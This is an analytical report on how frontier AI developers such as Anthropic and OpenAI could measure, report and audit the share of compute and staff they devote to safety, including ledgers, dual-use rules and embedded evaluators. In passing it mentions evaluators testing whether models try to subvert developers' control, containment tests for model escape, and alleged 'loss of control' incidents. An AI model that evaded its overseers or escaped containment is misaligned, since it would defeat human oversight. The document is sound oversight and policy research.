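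Anthropic announced the larger staff move on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also said Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The decision was a change of course for a company that had said in August that it didn't need to slow down, as The Next Web reported at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

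The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help with research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is useful because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer can use it. It also leaves at least two weeks in which testers could examine the model before it starts this research. How much they get done depends on how many people and chips they have, and whether the tests are ready when training ends.

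Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size if Chinese developers kept working at the same speed.

A week of delay now also means more lost progress than it did a year ago. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all such progress stopped during the delay, Anthropic would lose as much in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve a year earlier. The actual loss should be smaller, since the company can continue other research while pre-training waits. The people working on safeguards still get only six extra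 weeks, although AI may speed up their work too.

Amodei described the setbacks in launching models as "costly delays", but the press reports of his essay don't include a figure for their cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that the delay cost little, because a share price can move for many reasons in one day and investors may have expected something worse.

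### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

A prospectus is a natural place to look for a safety budget because companies selling shares have to describe their costs and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This legally allows them to spend money on safety even when doing so doesn't increase profits, but the stated purpose doesn't specify how much they should spend.

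The compute figures reported from Anthropic's IPO filing don't separate safety from other uses. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This change shows why measuring safety spending as a share of revenue would be misleading. If safety work had taken a constant 4% of compute spending in both periods, it would have fallen from 8% of revenue to 2.2%, even though the dollar amount would have almost quadrupled.

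Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on studying economic changes and the effects of AI on society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This money is for economic and social research, which falls outside safety validation. For scale, the same amount would pay for more than 14 weeks of safety compute at the rate estimated above for July.

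The filing also describes the risk that dangerous abilities come to light only after release. Anthropic might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Most definitions of safety spending would include that retraining. A company that tested poorly and repaired its models after release could therefore report more safety spending than one that found the same faults early.

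Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes from it that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did. The Indian Express points out Anthropic's disclosure in the filing that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, which fits his reading less well.

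The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is stronger evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. He announced it eleven days after the company's shares began trading and did not make it conditional on a similar delay at OpenAI or Google. Mowshowitz may still be right about the filing's tone, but a company asking investors for money has good reason to sound ordinary, so a prospectus is an awkward source for judging how much profit its managers would give up.

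### Counts of staff and research papers

Outside estimates don't rely on a company's description of its own effort, but outsiders see only what companies and their employees make public. Glass.ai, a firm that gathers information about companies from the web, counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or at most 3.4%, but the companies objected to the count.

The exact number is doubtful because an engineer who spends half her time on red-teaming may describe herself only as an engineer, and an outsider has to decide whether security staff and content moderators count. If Anthropic's 60 research teams averaged about six people each, they alone would match Glass.ai's total for all four companies, so either those teams were very small or the two counts used different definitions.

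The estimate is still useful for a rough calculation. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be at most 6.8% of employees. If it were also the case that only half of all employees were technical, safety staff would make up at most 13.6% of technical staff, which is four times the original percentage but still a minority.

Research papers are easier to count than employees. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covered 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index began in 2023. A language model read only the titles and estimated the probability that each publication concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

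The clearest trend was a decline in the safety share of Anthropic's publications. The author suggests that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its work around 2023, but adds that the share may also have fallen because Anthropic's product and capability teams began to publish more. If a company published ten safety papers in each of two years but increased its other papers from ten to thirty, the safety share would fall from 50% to 25% even though the company did no less safety research.

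The method adds errors of its own. Each title's probability of being about safety is rounded to 0 or 1, so ten papers with a 40% chance each count as zero safety papers, although the expected number is four. The samples are also small, with Anthropic's 86 posts averaging about 17 per year. If the true safety share were 50%, the 90% interval for one year's result would run from about 30% to 70% because of random variation alone. Fitting a curve across neighbouring years reduces this problem, but it can't correct titles that the language model misclassified.

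Publication counts also measure resources poorly because a short blog post counts as much as a project that took a year. Companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and to publish safety research, which improves their reputation and may help others make their models safer. Safety therefore probably makes up a larger share of what they publish than of the work they do.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The estimate covers research across the whole field, including universities, and most of that research predates ChatGPT. It is sometimes used in arguments about company budgets, but it doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic divides its staff or chips now.

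### The figures together

The percentages in the table have different totals, so their order gives no ranking of the companies.

| Figure | Percentage of what | Date | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Anthropic's research compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 12% | Anthropic's compute for research carried out by AI itself, in Reuters' description | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic |
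| 20%, pledged but reportedly never provided | Compute that OpenAI had secured when it made the pledge | July 2023 | OpenAI; Fortune reported the failure |
| 5–10%, moved to safety work | OpenAI's compute | September 2026 | OpenAI's research chief |
| About 16 people left out of 30 (53%) | OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence | August 2024 | Kokotajlo, a former employee |
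| More than 100 people moved (about 2%) | All Anthropic employees at the end of September 2026 | November 2026 | Anthropic; percentage calculated from its headcount |
| 373 people (at most 3.4%) | More than 11,000 employees at four AI companies | By late 2026 | Glass.ai |
| A falling share | Anthropic's publications, 2021–2025 | January 2026 | *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* |
| About 2% | AI papers across the whole field | 2017–2022 | Georgetown University |

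## What should count as safety spending?

So far, each company has chosen its own numerator and denominator when calculating its safety share. It also chooses the period, how to classify dual-use work, and whether to count idle chips. These choices can change the percentage by more than most real changes in the company's priorities would.

### One company, four safety shares

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) show what a full account of a developer's compute might look like. They mainly want to pace AI, or deliberately slow the growth of its capabilities, by moving compute out of capability research. They invented the company in their example, so its figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

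| Use | Percentage of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Non-capability research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% covers customer conversations that the company later trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing them. Dean and Larsen describe it as a subset of customer use, but the figures add up to 100% only if the 2% is counted in addition to the 19%. Their headline figure of 66% for capability research evidently includes the 2%.

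Suppose for now that all the non-capability research is safety work. The company could then report any of these percentages:

| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Non-capability research (4) | Research compute (64 + 4 = 68) | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers (8) | All compute except idle chips (93) | 8.6% |

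All four figures are accurate, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. The 5.9% happens to be close to the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for a week in July, but it isn't evidence for that figure because the company in this example is invented.

The table also generously counts all non-capability research as safety research. Non-capability research is any research that does little to make models more capable, which could include designing a product feature or studying the job market. If half of it were work of that kind, safety research would take 2.9% of research compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests reporting safety research as its own category, which would be a better basis for calculating a safety share.

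A percentage can also rise much faster than the work it measures. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a second ledger for the same company after it has slowed down. Capability research falls to 19% of all compute, serving customers grows to 51%, and non-capability research grows from 4% to 11%. As a share of research compute, non-capability research rises from 5.9% to 37%, a sixfold increase, although the company does less than three times as much of it. The rest of the increase comes from total research compute shrinking from 68 units to 30.

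### Logging and sorting the jobs

Dean and Larsen would have each developer build such a ledger from a database with an entry for every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the GPU-hours, the chip type and the time, along with details that depend on the kind of job. A company's bills can't replace this database, because an invoice for rented chips doesn't show what the chips were used for.

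| Kind of job | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Its owner, the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that started it, if there was one |
| Serving customers | The account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of a model | The same details, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
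| Monitoring | Its owner, the model, the amount of text, and the jobs it checks |

The company would also keep transcripts, except where it has promised a customer not to store them. It would record the links between jobs because AI agents now start a lot of the research themselves. If an agent uses 5 GPU-hours to write some code and then launches a training experiment that uses 5,000, the link shows that the 5 hours were part of the same capability work.

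Next, the company has to convert hours on different chips to a common unit. Epoch AI does this by comparing each chip's rated speed on 8-bit calculations with that of an Nvidia H100. By that measure, Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about 0.66 of an H100 and Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53. If a developer ran safety work for 1,000 hours on a Trainium2 and capability work for 1,000 hours on a GB200, safety would make up half of the GPU-hours but only 21% of the computing power. A company that moved its safety teams to older chips could therefore keep safety's share of GPU-hours steady while giving those teams much less computing power. Rated speed isn't the same as speed on a real job, so two companies need to use the same conversion table for their figures to be comparable.

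People and AI models would then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Typical examples are running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally to help with any of this. But they define non-capability research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities, so a job with a small positive effect fits both definitions. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter much as long as companies can't classify work that improves capabilities a lot as non-capability work.

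Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips kept ready in case others fail, equipment that is down, and new racks that aren't in use yet.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects picked at random, weighted by compute, so that readers can see what the company put in the category. If a tenth of the non-capability compute were really capability work, 30 independent picks would have a 96% chance of including some of it (1 − 0.9³⁰). Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description, and whether outsiders can catch deliberate misreporting is a separate problem. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

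### What goes on top of the fraction

Safety research and safety testing clearly belong in the numerator. Safety training that has no other purpose also belongs there, but on a separate line from testing.

Safeguards that run while customers use a model are a worse fit, because the compute they use depends on the number of customers and the safeguards' efficiency. In the invented ledger, the classifiers use 4 units of compute to protect 21 units of customer use, an overhead of about 19%. If the company's engineers cut that to 1%, as Anthropic says it did with its own classifiers, the classifiers would need about 0.2 units. The combined safety share would fall from 8% to 4.2% of all compute, even if the new classifiers caught as much as the old ones. The company should report these safeguards separately, so that nobody mistakes better engineering for a cut in safety work.

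Whether security work counts as safety validation depends on what it protects against. Building and testing an isolated computer system that a model can't break out of counts, because it helps keep the model from acting without permission, but protecting the model from thieves does not. Some equipment serves both purposes, and any split of its cost would be a guess. The simplest rule is to include in the safety share only security work whose stated purpose is to contain the model, such as testing whether it can escape.

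### What goes underneath, and for how long

Research compute is the best single denominator for comparing companies, mainly because total compute changes with sales. Suppose the company in the ledger rents more chips to serve twice as many customers, and the compute for its classifiers grows in proportion. Its total compute rises from 100 to 125, so non-capability research falls from 4% to 3.2% of the total, even though the researchers have as much compute as before.

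Using research compute also avoids most of the argument over Claude or GPT models that run on a cloud provider's chips. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control those chips and so may be unable to move them to research. It makes little sense to mark a company down for not doing safety work on chips it can't use for any research.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get chips from parent companies that also use AI for other purposes, such as recommending advertisements. Epoch AI tries to leave those uses out of its estimates but isn't sure how much of DeepMind's research supports them. For these companies, the report would have to name the teams and products included in the total.

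Staff numbers capture work that needs people more than chips, such as reading transcripts or designing a test. A dollar total can combine chips and people, but it also changes with prices. A company that rented chips at short notice for twice the usual price would report twice the spending on chips for the same tests. It is better to report GPU-hours and staff numbers separately, with the dollar budget optional.

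Idle chips should stay out of the total, because chips can sit idle for reasons unrelated to a company's priorities, such as a broken rack. But if a company stops a training run for safety reasons and leaves the chips unused, it has given something up, and excluding those chips shrinks the total and raises its safety share. It would be clearer to report the halt as a delay, with the number of chips affected.

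The reporting period matters because testing comes in bursts. A company that releases a model every 26 weeks might use 10% of its research compute for testing in four of those weeks and 1% in the other 22. Reports every two weeks would show either 10% or 1%, while the figure for the whole cycle would be 2.4% if research compute stayed level. Frequent reports are useful for spotting changes, but comparisons between companies need to cover at least a full release cycle, and a year is safer.

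Companies should calculate the annual figure from total GPU-hours, because averaging the percentages gives too much weight to early periods when they used less compute. If safety work took 10 of 100 GPU-hours in the first half of a year (10%) and 12 of 300 in the second (4%), the average of the two percentages would be 7%, but the share for the whole year would be 22 of 400, or 5.5%.

### Dual-use work

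How a company counts dual-use work can matter more than all the choices discussed so far. If 10 of the 64 units of capability research in the ledger also made models safer, reclassifying them as safety research would raise the safety share of research compute from 5.9% to 20.6%.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) is the most careful attempt to draw this line. It looks for a definition that a law or voluntary agreement could use to restrict compute for capability research. The definition has to meet three requirements: (1) cutting the compute used for "capabilities activities" would substantially slow AI progress, (2) this would hold even if companies reframed their work to avoid the label, and (3) reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

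Westover and Sheffield point out that calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity would meet all three. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use the remaining compute to improve safety and lets them keep serving outside customers, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their scheme therefore exempts some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both of these exemptions if they prove too hard to judge.

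They would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. They also treat jobs that need little compute as negligible, so it doesn't matter much how those are classified. Both positions make sense for a cap on capability research. If a company mislabels 2 of its 64 units of capability research as safety work, its capability figure falls by only 3%.

The same mistake raises its safety figure from 4 units to 6, an increase of 50%. A rule that is precise enough for a cap can therefore be far too loose for a safety share. Small jobs also matter more, because much safety research consists of them. If regulators dropped the exemption for narrow safety activities, the cap would still work, but there would be no safety figure to report.

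Dean and Larsen's preference for overcounting capability work is still a sensible starting point for measuring a safety share, because companies benefit from labeling work as "safety" and a stricter rule gives them less room to do so. Anthropic used a milder rule for its 6% figure, counting work as capability research if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Dean and Larsen's rule would also exclude work that was mostly about safety but made models slightly more capable, so it would probably put Anthropic's share below 6%.

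But a strict rule gives no credit for some of the most useful work. Suppose a new training method makes a model both more honest and better at programming. A manager with a target for the safety share would have a reason to drop it for a less effective method with no commercial value. Counting half of dual-use compute as safety wouldn't help much, since nobody can tell from the log whether 50% is closer to the truth than 10% or 90%.

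A separate line for dual-use work would deal with both problems. Readers could calculate a low safety share without it and a high one with it, which in the example above would be 5.9% and 20.6%. The gap between the two shows how much depends on the company's judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes that the public track three things: how compute is allocated, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Adding a dual-use line to the compute figures would take little extra work, since a company that follows Anthropic's rule already has to identify dual-use jobs before it counts them as capability work.

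### Three hard cases

RLHF that also improves the product is the most common case. Suppose a run uses 10,000 GPU-hours, including 600 on prompts that the company added only to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Those 600 hours are safety training. The rest is dual-use if the raters rewarded harmlessness along with helpfulness, and capability work if they put helpfulness first, as OpenAI told its raters to do when it trained InstructGPT. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole run would count as capability work unless the company logged the 600 hours separately. An advantage of this rule is that it gives companies a reason to keep better records.

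This works only if the safety part can be separated from the rest. If the developer instead stops rewarding cheating across every task, the whole training run should count as dual-use or capability work, and the only measurable safety input is the staff who designed the change.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, is harder to classify because nobody knows in advance how a finding will be used. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the hope that it will let people steer models to become "more performant, reliable, and aligned", and lists detecting deception in a running model as one possible use. Suppose a team spends 2,000 GPU-hours finding the pattern of activity that goes with deception, and a training team later uses the same tool to pick better training data in experiments that take 50,000 GPU-hours. Should the original 2,000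 hours then count as capability work too?

Under a rule that excludes anything with a positive effect on capabilities, the 2,000 hours should be reclassified, and the company would have to keep revising old reports. Classifying each job by its purpose when it ran is more practical. The 2,000 hours then stay under safety research, and the 50,000 hours count as capability work. A company could abuse this rule by claiming a safety purpose for every job, so it needs something like Dean and Larsen's random sample of projects. If the team already planned to use its findings for both safety and capabilities, the work was dual-use from the start.

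Evaluations can turn into training. Dean and Larsen's sample log lists a 12,400 GPU-hour research job that runs a program called "evals.py" on data called "rl-envs-v2". The program's name suggests testing, but the data's name suggests reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that a model practises on. The job could be evaluation or training, but a classifier that relied on the program's name would label it an evaluation.

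One workable rule is to count a job as safety testing only if the model doesn't learn from it. If a developer trains a model on the attacks that fooled it, those hours count as safety training. Hours spent using hacking tasks to make the model a better hacker count as capability work, even if a safety team wrote the tasks.

A test can also become a target when a developer uses it to choose between models, even if none of them was trained on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all of which fail 2% of the time. It tests each version 1,000 times and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Random variation has a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, and the best of 20 results will typically be almost 1.9 standard deviations better than average. The chosen version will appear to fail about 1.2% of the time, though it is no safer than the others. The hours spent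 choosing it were part of making the model, so only a new test, with tasks that weren't used to choose it, should count as testing the finished product.

### What research statistics can teach

Governments had a similar problem in the early 1960s, when countries counted research and development differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded with the Frascati Manual, named after the Italian town where experts discussed it in 1963. The current edition, the seventh, dates from 2015.

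The Frascati Manual classifies activities by what they involve, not by which department does them. To count as research and development, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. An AI standard should likewise classify the work itself, because both safety teams and product teams can spend a month on either red-teaming or product improvements.

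General criteria weren't enough, so the manual also includes rulings on particular cases. Drug trials before approval normally count as research and development, but trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. A standard for safety work would need similar rulings on RLHF, interpretability and reused evaluations. It would also need new rulings as methods change, and far more often than the manual, which has had seven editions in about half a century.

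The manual's method of counting staff can be applied directly to safety work. Someone who spends 30% of her time on research counts as 0.3 of a full-time researcher. An engineer who spends half her week on red-teaming would likewise count as 0.5 of a full-time safety worker, whereas outside counts of "safety staff" either miss her or include her in full. The manual also prevents double counting by separating research that an organisation performs from research that it pays others to do. If a developer hires an outside firm to attack its model, the firm's hours should be recorded as bought-in testing, separately from the work of the developer's own staff.

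Other parts of the manual don't fit AI safety work. It measures money and people but has no unit for computing, such as the GPU-hour. It divides research into basic research, applied research and experimental development, and safety work can fall into any of them. It also excludes routine testing, so running a standard set of evaluations on the latest model might not count as research and development. If a company reported its testing costs as a share of its official research budget, that budget might not include those costs. An AI standard would have to explicitly include safety testing in the total.

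Statistical agencies also usually publish industry or national totals and keep each company's answers confidential, so a company gains little prestige from a flattering answer. Customers and investors would see a safety share under the company's own name, so the wording of each category matters much more.

### The smallest useful set of figures

Readers could compare two companies' safety spending if each company published eight figures for the same year and used the same table to convert between chips. Six of the figures measure compute, and two count staff in full-time equivalents. The example table gives these figures for two invented companies, with compute in millions of H100-equivalent hours.

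| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| All compute in use, without idle chips | 1,000 | 400 |
| Research compute | 600 | 300 |
| Safety research and safety training | 12 | 9 |
| Safety testing | 3 | 6 |
| Dual-use work | 60 | 15 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 30 | 4 |
| Safety staff | 120 | 90 |
| All technical staff | 2,000 | 900 |

Research compute here includes the safety research, training, testing and dual-use work, but not safeguards or monitoring. Companies publish amounts so that readers can calculate the percentages they need. Anything a company can't confidently classify as safety goes under dual-use or stays in the rest of research compute.

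Without these figures, company A could report that its safety work equals 17.5% of its research compute. It would count its safety research, training, testing, dual-use work and safeguards, even though the safeguards aren't part of the research total. Company B might report 3.75% by counting only its safety research, training and testing, and dividing by all its compute. Anyone comparing the two percentages would conclude that A was making nearly five times the effort.

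Measured the same way, safety research, training and testing take 2.5% of A's research compute and 5% of B's. Safety staff make up 6% of A's technical staff and 10% of B's. B also uses twice as much compute for testing as A, despite being less than half its size. Adding dual-use work reverses the order, with 12.5% for A and 10% for B. Ranking them on safety work as a whole would therefore first require finding out how much of A's dual-use work it would have done anyway to improve its products.

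## Who could check the figures, and which rules ask for them?

The comparison between companies A and B is valid only if both filled in the table correctly. Either could lie, but to lie about compute it would need help from people who know which jobs ran on which chips, and some of them may later talk to a regulator. Misleading figures that everyone at the company believes are probably more common than lies, and they are harder to punish.

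### Wrong without a lie

Relabelling projects is the easiest way to raise the reported safety share. A project to stop a programming agent from deleting files it shouldn't touch can accurately be called either safety work or product work. Suppose a company has twelve such projects, each using 0.25% of its research compute, and their leaders know that management would like a higher safety share. If all twelve leaders relabel their projects from product to safety, the share rises from 6% to 9%.

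Dean and Larsen count this among the attacks on their scheme that worry them most, partly because it needs no explicit deceit. The other attack they single out is external compute, which is work done on chips that never appear in the company's log. A developer with 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, might pay a contractor to produce training data that would have taken 25 units in-house. Its research compute would fall to 75 units and its safety share would rise from 6% to 8%, even though the same amount of capability work gets done.

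Lifland describes two versions that are harder to spot. A company could have the public version of its model do AI research, so that the compute looks like customer use, and then use the results internally. Or it could do its research with another company's model, which would run on a competitor's chips.

If a rule covers only computing jobs above a certain size, a developer can also avoid it by splitting a large job into pieces below the limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied what cloud providers could realistically observe and concluded that the providers could probably detect this splitting. That helps with rented chips, but a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to notice.

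Chance and the choice of week can both skew a figure based on a single sample week. Suppose a company's true safety share averages 6% and varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If someone publishes the highest of eight weekly figures, it will typically be about 8%. They may have had a decent reason for their choice, such as avoiding a week with an outage. Fixing the dates in advance or publishing every period prevents this kind of selection.

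Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. If a board ties bonuses to a 10% safety share, the quickest way to get there from 6% is to run the existing evaluations more often. Running a test 100 times instead of 10 takes ten times the compute and gives a more precise result, but it won't reveal a fault that the test wasn't designed to detect.

### What an auditor would have to establish

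According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Confirming the second point requires an inventory of chips as well as a log of jobs. If the invented company in Dean and Larsen's ledger hid 5% of its compute, that would be more than it uses for all its non-capability research.

Dean and Larsen propose that an outside auditor verify each fortnightly report. The report would include the split of compute, the random sample of about 30 projects, and an explanation of how the company made and audited its estimate. It would also list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, estimate the error rate, and give the conversion ratios between chips. Dean and Larsen also want the company to state explicitly that it isn't using external compute or misclassifying capability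 work, so that it would be harder to blame either practice later on a gap in the reporting rules.

The sample of projects would be more useful to an auditor who could open the code than to a reader who sees only a description. Suppose the auditor finds that 3 of 30 projects were really capability work. The best estimate is that 10% of the category is mislabelled, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Narrowing it to roughly three points either way would take almost 400 projects. An auditor could reach that number by combining fortnightly samples, provided the company's habits didn't change between them.

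Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when companies would have much stronger reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. This estimate for a proposed system rests on their argument about how the attacks and countermeasures would work, not on a trial in which one team tried to hide compute and another tried to find it.

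Even if the estimate is right, an error that is acceptable for enforcing a cap on capability research might be too large for measuring a safety share. In the ledger, 6% of the 64 units of capability research is 3.8 units, almost as much as the entire non-capability category. If the 6% refers to all compute, the possible error is bigger than that category. A reliable safety share would require auditing the non-capability category much more closely than capability research.

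### Who answers for a false figure

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is carrying out its framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, Anthropic's safety compute in July cost about $14 million per week, by the rough estimate given earlier. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the leaders of those twelve borderline projects could probably rely on that exemption.

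For these reasons, Dean and Larsen want the figures to move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so shareholders could sue and regulators could act if its financial reports contained a false figure. Dean and Larsen expect such a requirement to make companies do a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying. They accept that it wouldn't stop an executive determined to deceive, or a conspiracy unknown to the leadership.

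### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to such an auditor so far is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give third-party evaluators access like an employee's. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he conceded in the same essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable". Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

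Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs, and an outsider can't judge those controls by sending questions to the model.

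On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
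| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site; an eight-week follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; publishes some findings |

This is a large increase in outsiders' time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days, while Apollo Research's team alone would have about 500 if all six worked full time. The earlier visitors had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one visitor described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor checking a log of every job at an AI company would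 have the same problem.

The assessors still have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

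The assessors' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement, and an auditor of compute figures would need it too. Transluce has less freedom, since it can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* still promises independent insights for the public as well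 as the company.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree. They have first-hand knowledge from working closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, but they also have a grievance, because OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and that nobody could tell him why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

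None of the four assessments covers how OpenAI divides its compute, so the company's statement that 5 to 10% of its compute moved to safety work will remain unverified even if all four pilots go well. The assessments also do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check would be close to the third-party assessment of safety and security practices that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

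Anthropic's arrangements were less well documented by early December. METR used the company's internal data to estimate the speed of AI progress, but the 6% safety share is still Anthropic's own figure. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay described steps Anthropic had taken on its own towards the legislation he wants.

### What the rules require

If outside evaluators aren't checking the safety share, a law could require companies to publish it and have it audited. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to addressing resources. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits their management bodies to overseeing the allocation of staff, money and compute to the people responsible for managing severe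 risks, in proportion to those risks. It also says that evaluation teams should have adequate time, compute and engineering support.

The code doesn't set a safety budget, and a company can comply without telling the public what it spent. People can disagree about what "adequate" means, but a regulator can at least ask how the company decided its resources were enough. The possible fines are also far larger than California's. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

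SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, notify the state of serious incidents, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company could meet all these requirements with a safety team of any size, as long as it described its procedures accurately.

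California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A verified record of how OpenAI divided its compute would be useful evidence for either side on the claim about culture.

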